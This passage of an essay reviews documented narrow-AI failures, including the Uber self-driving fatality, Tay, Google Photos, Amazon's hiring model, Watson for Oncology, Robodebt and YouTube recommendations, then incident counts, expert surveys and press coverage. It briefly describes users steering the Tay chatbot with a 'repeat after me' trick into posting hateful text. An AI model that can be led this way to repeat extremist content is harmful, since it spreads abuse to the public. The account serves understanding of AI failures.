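| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicts that this vehicle will continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other", losing her track each time |
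| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclasses her as a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | – | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclasses her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclasses her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The hold ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
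| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software kept deleting the record of her positions that would have shown this. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving parallel to the car. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

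Uber deliberately delayed hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a situation called for braking beyond a set limit, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

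The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have worked.

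The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be the safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, which Tempe police identified as *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly, and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's crossing where she did, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment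 in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The misclassification was a failure of AI, but engineers and managers chose to hold off braking, disable the Volvo brakes and use a single operator. This division of blame is less useful for newer cars such as Waymo's taxis, which normally have nobody at the wheel. The NTSB is investigating a collision in early 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

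### Systems that learned the wrong thing

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within about 16 hours Tay was denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. The headlines about Tay were accurate, unlike those of 2017 claiming that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm. But many of the worst posts appeared because users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me", while others were replies that Tay composed itself. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised two days later, blaming a "coordinated attack" and admitting that the company had overlooked the weakness it exploited. He added that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had talked with some 40 million people without such trouble.

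Microsoft never published a breakdown of how much Tay had parroted and how much it had learned, so the common summary that Twitter taught it racism in a day is only partly established. The same weakness appeared in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). xAI blamed a code change that had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

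The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* reports that in June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software engineer in Brooklyn, found more than 80 of his photographs of a Black friend at a concert in a folder that Google Photos had labelled "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The company attributed the failure to training the software on too few photographs of Black people.

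Google's immediate remedy was to block the word. WIRED tested the service in 2018 and found that it recognised baboons but could not find gorillas or chimpanzees, according to a report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such cases. Google confirmed that it had censored "gorilla" in searches and tags. The New York Times reported in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that the block remained eight years after the mistake and that Apple's photo software had a similar gap.

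Google's block on searches for gorillas may have been a precaution against a rare error, although critics treated it as proof that the company could not solve the problem. If software mislabeled only one in a million photographs of people as gorillas, a service holding a billion such photographs would still produce a thousand of these insults. A company could reasonably decide that searching for gorillas was not worth that risk. An average accuracy figure would not reflect this, because it counts the insult the same as mistaking a muffin for a cake.

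Amazon's hiring tool became the standard example of sexist AI after Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models gave applicants one to five stars. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore particular terms but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

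The tool also frequently recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random, so bias was not the only reason to abandon it. People retelling the story often omit this, and they tend to assume that women missed out on jobs because of the tool. Dastin's informants said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its output. Both accounts can be true only if looking at the tool's recommendations does not count as using it to evaluate candidates.

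Nobody has publicly identified a woman who was denied a job because of the tool. The case is good evidence that a hiring model can learn discrimination from past hiring, as in Suresh and Guttag's imaginary example, but weak evidence about harm to applicants. Such evidence would be hard to get. Critics told Dastin that applicants might never learn that an employer had used such software on them, which would make it very difficult to sue.

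### A cancer adviser trained on invented patients

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals to recommend treatments for individual patients. In July 2018, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* drew on slides that Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM's health division, had presented to colleagues a year earlier. According to the slides, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained the system on cases they made up. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM executives had told customers that the system learned from real patients. Only one or two doctors covered each cancer, so Watson mostly reproduced their preferences. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most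 cases.

In the most alarming example, Watson recommended that a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding receive a drug that carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this was part of a test and that no real patient had received the advice. STAT wrote that the slides did not mention any harm to patients. Fortune (2018) restated this as "no patients were harmed", which the slides could not establish. IBM told Fortune that the allegations were not "an accurate or timely representation", and pointed to the 230 hospitals using its cancer and genomics products.

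*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which the system's agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced cancers, for older patients, and where hospitals could not get the recommended drugs. Simple decision trees that encoded published guidelines agreed with the reference decisions at least 81% of the time in seven of the eight studies that tested them. These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, because the doctors may have been wrong. Norden had himself warned colleagues that IBM's agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

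Watson sometimes gave dangerous advice, but there is no public evidence that anyone was harmed by following it. The scandal was mainly that IBM sold the product before testing it properly and misdescribed how it worked. IBM sold much of its health-data business, including Watson products, in 2022.

### Benefit systems that ran on arithmetic

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. The system then sent those claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and could issue a finding of fraud if they didn't reply within about ten days. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

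The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. Robert Charette reported the results in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, involved a simpler mistake on a larger scale. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and counted the result as income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The scheme counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so she appears to have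 hidden A$13,000. The government then expected her to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Basing debts on averaging alone was unlawful, and government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. A Federal Court judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

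Campaigners regularly cited Robodebt and MiDAS as AI failures, and the AI Incident Database lists both. However, Robodebt did not learn from data, and its central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper. MiDAS also ran mostly on fixed rules. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, which would rule out Robodebt and probably most of MiDAS.

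These two cases are better described as failures of automated decision-making, and they are misleading as evidence about AI. A more capable model would not have made the Australian debts lawful, and a ban on machine learning would not have affected the scheme. There is still a reasonable argument for including them. In both schemes, officials removed human checks and left the accused to find the error. The Australian scheme also used average fortnightly income as a proxy for actual fortnightly income, just as the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues audited used spending as a proxy for illness. It hardly matters to someone who receives a false debt notice whether the software was machine learning or a spreadsheet. The two schemes also did documented damage to far more people than any of the other cases here, which fits poorly with the expectation that more sophisticated systems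 do more harm.

### YouTube and the road to extremism

The claim about YouTube was that its recommendations gradually led millions of viewers to more extreme videos. In a March 2018 New York Times essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described watching Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube and then getting recommendations for white supremacist videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She suspected that the recommendation software, which the company had built to keep people watching, promoted increasingly extreme videos because viewers stayed longer when each one was more extreme than the last. This explanation was plausible, and a YouTube executive had said that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time.

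The first large study, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), seemed to support her. It examined more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and found that many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented only on milder channels. But the comments could not establish why these people moved to far-right videos. They might have followed a recommendation, a friend's link or a growing interest, and the researchers did not have individual users' recommendations.

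Studies of actual viewing have given the theory less support. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) followed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. Viewers' political tastes on YouTube matched their tastes elsewhere on the web. Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked what YouTube recommended to a smaller panel in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or arrived from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who did not subscribe. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube, varied the slant of its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people, and found little short-term effect on their opinions.

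YouTube changed its software in January 2019 to recommend less of what it called borderline content, so the 2020 data cannot show what the earlier version did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues covered the earlier years, but a rare effect could go undetected even in a panel of that size. If the feed had radicalised one viewer in 10,000, the panel would have contained about 30 such viewers, while YouTube's two billion monthly users would have included 200,000. The strong claim that the feed routinely turned ordinary viewers into extremists now looks wrong. The evidence is much stronger that YouTube kept supplying extremist videos to people who had already chosen to watch them.

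### What incident counts measure

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts news reports from anyone. Its editors decide whether each report describes an event in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and group reports of the same event under one number. They have also added older cases, including most of those above. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to scan news in many languages, and its totals are much higher.

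A case generally enters the AI Incident Database only if journalists cover it and someone then submits the article. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people submit very few of the incidents that appear in the media, that nearly all the articles are in English, and that journalists favour surprising or controversial stories. Facts about cause and severity are often missing. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that such uncertainty is unavoidable.

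The effect is visible in the database's list of companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports 39 incidents for Tesla, the most of any company operating the systems, followed by 36 for Facebook and 28 for Google. This does not prove that Tesla's software did more harm than, say, a lender's, because a crash leaves wreckage and a police report, while a person wrongly refused a loan may never know that a program made the decision.

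Gradual harms are even harder to record. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that these lists define an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a system seldom produces an event that anyone would report. If YouTube did radicalise people slowly, an incident list would be unlikely to show it.

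The totals have nevertheless risen steeply. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. These numbers are also provisional because editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

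Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why such a rise is hard to interpret. A raw count mixes at least three things: how likely people are to report an incident, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Roughly,

recorded incidents = share reported × amount of use × harm per use

The 2025 total was 55% higher than the 2024 total. If the use of AI had doubled and the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by about 22%. If use had not changed but journalists had become 55% more likely to cover each incident, harm per use would have stayed the same. The count alone is consistent with either explanation, and with AI becoming more dangerous.

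The share of incidents that is reported can also rise or fall. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, but failures stop being news once they become routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the database increasingly understates the number of incidents.

The entries also vary enormously in scale. One covers Brown's death and another covers Robodebt's hundreds of thousands of debts. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this variation when they searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The number of matching entries rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composites, which probably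 account for most of the increase. One of the three was based on OpenAI's own statement about its users, and a disclosure like that can change the estimate far more than a year of new cases.

Annual totals therefore give a minimum number of incidents and a good idea of their variety. They cannot show whether AI was safer in 2018 than in 2025, because the database did not exist in 2018 and its editors later had to collect that year's incidents from press coverage. The companies involved have also changed. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This could reflect a shift in harm from cars and social media to chatbots, but it could equally reflect changes in what people use and what reporters cover.

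Compulsory reporting could eventually provide better numbers, as it has in aviation. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for the authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of leading developers, and it doesn't require publication either. Neither law would give the public a count of wrongful fraud findings like Michigan's.

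## What experts told the public

Few people read accident reports or articles in *Science*, so experts described such findings in newspaper essays, popular books and magazine columns, where they generalized from particular failures to a claim about AI as a whole. By 2016 they had good evidence that narrow AI was already doing damage, but it came from fewer sources than the number of essays suggests. Later surveys found that many machine-learning researchers shared the concern.

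### The case against systems already in use

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, began her June 2016 essay in the New York Times by complaining that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Her own examples included Google software that had labelled Black people as gorillas, Nikon cameras that had misread Asian faces as blinking, and Hewlett-Packard webcams that had trouble recognising dark skin. The most serious was the racial disparity that ProPublica had found in COMPAS scores a month earlier.

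Crawford told New York Times readers that nobody knew why the predictions were so skewed, because the company kept its formulas secret. Chouldechova later explained much of the disparity with an equation, and publishing the formulas would not have removed it. Secrecy was still a fair complaint, because defendants could not check how the company had arrived at their scores.

The popular blog Boing Boing reprinted a passage in which Crawford wrote that the loudest voices worrying about superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". This may explain why some rich men overlooked biased bail scores, but it has no bearing on whether they were right about superintelligence.

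In their *Nature* comment that October, Crawford and Calo added less well-known evidence. A 2013 study had found that Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. Chicago police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a September 2016 study indicated that this made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime.

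Crawford and Calo's most instructive case was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It generally worked well but rated patients with asthma as safe to send home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as having needed further care. They wrote that the model "instructed doctors" to send such patients home, which overstates what happened, because this was a research model and the researchers caught the flaw before any doctor relied on it.

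Crawford and Calo also argued that the usual safeguards were inadequate. Companies tended to follow the rules and fix embarrassments afterwards, as Google had done with its photo labels. Some designers consulted future users about their values, but usually assumed that the system would be built. Philosophers debated whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable crash, which offered little help in deciding how safe the car should be before it went on the road. That question became urgent seventeen months later, when a self-driving Uber was involved in a fatal crash in Arizona.

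They proposed "social-systems analysis", a study of a system's effects on everyone involved at every stage from conception to regulation. In Chicago this might mean asking residents about the policing that had produced the data, and checking whether the police used similar software to identify officers likely to commit misconduct. The proposal was vague about how to weigh the answers. But unlike a comparison of error rates, it could lead to the conclusion that nobody should build the system.

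Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, reached a larger audience with her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). The title refers to scoring models that are opaque, operate on a large scale and damage people's lives. One of her main examples was Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, DC, who was well regarded by her principal and her pupils' parents. The school district dismissed her in 2011 after she scored poorly on a formula that estimated how much teachers had raised their pupils' test scores. She suspected that other teachers had inflated her pupils' scores the year before, which would have made the pupils seem to fall behind in her class.

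O'Neil was particularly concerned about models that help make their own predictions come true. If an employer rejects applicants with bad credit, those applicants may fall further behind on their bills and look even worse to the next employer. She explains persuasively how such damage happens but says little about how often. She defined her subject as models that do damage, so the book could not show what share of all scoring models are harmful. Many of her examples, including college rankings, also count as AI only under a broad definition.

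The AI Now reports called for action on these complaints. Crawford wrote the first with Meredith Whittaker and four others, and they submitted it to the White House science office in 2016, according to Crawford's list of publications. The next year she and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. In its 2017 report the institute urged public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. By December 2019 it wanted governments to ban the use of supposed emotion-reading software in important decisions such as hiring.

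The AI Now Institute has since directed more of its criticism at the companies themselves, arguing in 2023 that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Better audits would not address that objection, because a fair and accurate system can still make its owner more powerful.

### Jobs as the "real" danger

Many experts who dismissed superintelligence were more concerned about unemployment than about bias. When the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng called in 2018 for an end to "AGI nonsense", he put job losses and stagnant wages first on his list of urgent problems and discrimination third.

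Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin argued in *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real* (2017) that the case for existential risk rested mostly on "mere logical possibility". They wrote that people need an estimate of a threat's likelihood and an understanding of how it would come about to respond sensibly, and that scientists had both for climate change but neither for superintelligence. The viewpoint, published in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, did not mention discrimination.

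Dubhashi and Lappin also pointed out that nearly all the recent progress had come from training on labelled examples for narrow tasks, whereas most data has no labels. This point soon became outdated, because the general-purpose models that followed learned mostly from unlabelled text, but their demand for a credible estimate of the risk is harder to dismiss.

The danger that Dubhashi and Lappin called real was also largely a forecast. They cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in some Western economies over the next few decades. Machines were already replacing some workers, but mass unemployment had not happened. Dubhashi and Lappin were therefore comparing two predictions, though the mechanism behind job losses was better understood.

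In *The Great AI Paradox*, Bergstein (2017) made both complaints, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the problems even relatively dumb computers are causing". Bergstein was a journalist, the editor at large of MIT Technology Review, and was mostly discussing other people's books, though people have cited the article as an expert's view. His examples of present-day harm, which take up a few lines, are racial bias in decisions about loans and bail, hoaxes spreading on Google and Facebook, and automated cyberattacks. He gave no figures for any of them.

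The publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that companies were using automation mainly to cut costs. He gave the example of companies that use software to set part-time workers' shifts and pass the savings to shareholders instead of spending them on training or research.

*The Great AI Paradox* uses the computer scientist Hector Levesque's question of how a crocodile would do in a steeplechase to show how far machines were from real intelligence. A person knows at once that crocodiles can't jump hedges, but a program that searched for "crocodile" and "steeplechase" together would find nothing useful. This part of the article is out of date because the chatbots of 2026 answer such questions easily, but the article's complaint about bail scores doesn't depend on it.

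### Using narrow AI to warn about AGI

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, started from the same distinction and reached the opposite conclusion. In his widely syndicated 2018 column *In order to prepare for the impact of AI*, he reassured readers that narrow AI "remains under human control" and warned that AGI might not. This overstated human control over narrow AI. The operator of Uber's test car had control only in a formal sense, having taken the wheel an instant before the impact.

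However, Baum named four scholars who disagreed with him and described them as distinguished people whose opinions deserved serious attention. Two thought that AI could never outsmart humanity, and two thought it was far too early to worry. He also listed five who did worry, including the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He had counted 45 projects to develop AGI, in 30 countries, and thought it unwise to assume that all of them would fail.

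Baum and Bergstein compared AGI to an asteroid strike. Bergstein was glad that NASA was watching the sky, but he thought people had more pressing problems because nobody knew of an asteroid on course for Earth. Baum noted that Congress had asked NASA to track asteroids even though the odds of a collision were about one in 5,000 per century. He put the odds of an AGI catastrophe over the next century as high as one in 100, or even one in 10. That would make it 50 to 500 times as likely as a collision.

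Baum's conclusion would follow if his numbers were anywhere near right, but he judged them from the pace of research and "the strength of expert concern" rather than calculating them. A reader who took his column as further evidence of expert concern would count the same opinions twice.

### How much an expert's word proves

The critics of narrow AI had a similar problem with double counting. Crawford's essay and the *Nature* comment both took their most serious example from ProPublica, which had studied one product in one Florida county. Bergstein mentioned racial bias in bail decisions but added no new evidence, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

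Joy Buolamwini had stronger evidence when she wrote in the New York Times in June 2018. As a student, she had to borrow her white roommate's face to finish a coding assignment because the software could not detect her own. She and Gebru had since measured similar failures in *Gender Shades*, so she did not have to rely on that experience.

Experts can also explain how a failure comes about. An explanation of what happened to the asthma patients lets a reader see why more data from the same hospital would not help. The essayists could say little about how common such failures were, because nobody had counted them. Technical knowledge also could not settle how much a refused loan today should matter compared with a small chance of catastrophe later, because that depends partly on values, on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority.

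### Whether the outspoken were typical

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out whether leading researchers shared Bostrom's fears. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honors for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

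Of the eighty fellows who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that Etzioni had not asked the experts whether they were worried. He had reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and inferred that experts who gave that answer were not worried. Russell had given that answer and was worried. Bostrom himself thought that the typical dates in his own surveys of experts were too early. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the headline could as easily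 have been that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. That would also have been a stretch, since experts could express doubt only by answering "never".

Dafoe and Russell cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as better evidence. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" for humanity or worse. The survey shows that some leading researchers shared the worries of outsiders like Musk and Hawking. It doesn't establish that most expected a catastrophe, because few replied and an outcome can be bad on balance without causing human extinction.

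Etzioni replied that they still disagreed on many details, and apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell argued more convincingly about what the poll meant. But neither Etzioni's poll nor the survey results they cited covered harm from systems already in use, so the exchange did not show whether Crawford's view was common.

In July and August 2018, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, academics, business people and activists about life with AI in 2030. They received 979 responses. The sample was not random, so the results describe only the people who chose to answer. In Pew Research Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018), the most common concerns were loss of control over one's life, surveillance and the misuse of data, lost jobs, dependence on machines, and cybercrime and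 weaponised information. Only a few respondents worried about the destruction of humanity.

Loss of control and dependence were among the most common concerns, probably partly because Pew's question had raised these ideas with every respondent. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner predicted that "both arms of this query" would come true, with AI enhancing people's abilities and diminishing their autonomy and agency. Another respondent began his answer by observing that the keyword in the query was "dependence".

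The written answers are more useful than the ranking because they contain reasons. Thad Hall, a political researcher, expected biases against disabled and older people to come to light, since people had mostly looked for bias by race and sex. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, thought there was a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that AI would leave everyone worse off.

The best evidence from the decade about ordinary researchers comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw five issues drawn at random from a list of 13 and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully over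 the next ten years. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

The five highest-rated issues were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy, and mass surveillance. Narrow AI was already causing problems in most of these areas, and the first two correspond to the COMPAS dispute and the deaths on the road. On this evidence, many of the people who built such systems shared Crawford and O'Neil's concern.

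The ranking of the issues is less informative because almost all averaged about 2.5 and no more than about 200 people rated each one. Hiring bias scored about 0.3 points lower than most of the others, even though hiring models can learn discrimination just as criminal risk models can. Perhaps respondents thought more was at stake in a courtroom. The list did not include human extinction, so the survey cannot show how they would have ranked it.

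On another question, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. Zhang and colleagues defined safety research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Someone worried about bail scores could support that as easily as someone worried about superintelligence. The figure was 47% in a 2016 survey, but that survey used a different definition, with examples that included research on long-term existential risks, so part of the increase may come from the new wording.

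### What researchers have said since

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, let researchers answer in their own words. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they had invited. They sorted the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into 51 categories, including these:

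| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasised the last figure and contrasted it with the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. Their categories make it look somewhat smaller, because adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment would bring it to as much as 10%, about the same as malicious use. The figure for bias would also rise if it were combined with inequality (3.8%). About 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men.

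When the same researchers could select as many harms as they liked, 77% chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). The low figures for single worries therefore don't mean that few researchers cared about them.

Existential risk looks much more prominent when researchers are asked to estimate its probability. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this with 2,778 researchers in October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is compatible with the 3.4%, since someone can see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake news.

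Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in that survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported his objection that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Grace and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect on the answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, a difference of 69 years, so the forecast deserves little weight.

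By late 2025, specialists in AI risk ranked different harms highest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. The 272 experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them over the next five years, and their most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), and disinformation (22.1%). Cyberattacks were on the 2019 list but not in its top five. Some of this change must come from asking different people a different question, but AI systems had also become far more useful to attackers than anything on sale in 2019.

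## What the press reported and whom it quoted

Most people heard from experts through journalists, who chose which experts to quote and which failures to report. Critics often complained that the coverage frightened readers with killer robots and that it repeated company publicity. Researchers who tallied newspaper coverage found some support for both complaints, but business stories took up far more space than stories about killer robots.

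These researchers used content analysis, which applies fixed rules to many news articles to count what they contain. They chose outlets and dates, searched a database for words such as "artificial intelligence", and wrote questions about each article, such as whether it mentioned a risk and which one. People or software then answered them for every article. Some studies also recorded each article's frame, the angle from which it presents its subject. For example, a reporter could use the same facts to present the Uber crash in Arizona as one company's mistake or as a sign of what automation will do to road safety.

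The counts do not measure an article's accuracy or readership, and experiments are needed to test whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Mostly a business story

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five newspapers from January 2009 to mid-September 2018 and found 2,485 articles that mentioned AI. Three graduate students coded a sample of 399, after a trial on 40 articles in which they scored an average of 0.8 on an index of agreement that corrects for chance. Because the coders sometimes disagreed, differences of a few percentage points in the results deserve little weight.

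The sample reflected each newspaper's share of the articles. The New York Times had published 1,475 of them and the New York Post only 14. The results therefore mostly describe the New York Times, which Fast and Horvitz had also used for their thirty-year study.

Business was the main topic of 143 articles, more than any other. The coders also noted whether each article mentioned risks, benefits, both or neither:

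| Main topic | Risks only | Benefits only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 15 | 51 | 31 | 46 |
| Science and technology | 23 | 24 | 29 | 20 |
| Politics and policy | 16 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Threats | 13 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Ethics | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The remaining 52 articles were about science fiction, entertainment, education and other subjects.

Chuan and colleagues reported that 52.9% of the articles named at least one benefit and 47.6% at least one risk, though their breakdown gives slightly different totals of 48.9% and 47.1%. On either set of figures, an article was about as likely to name a risk as a benefit. The three most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Bias, which had its own code, was less common.

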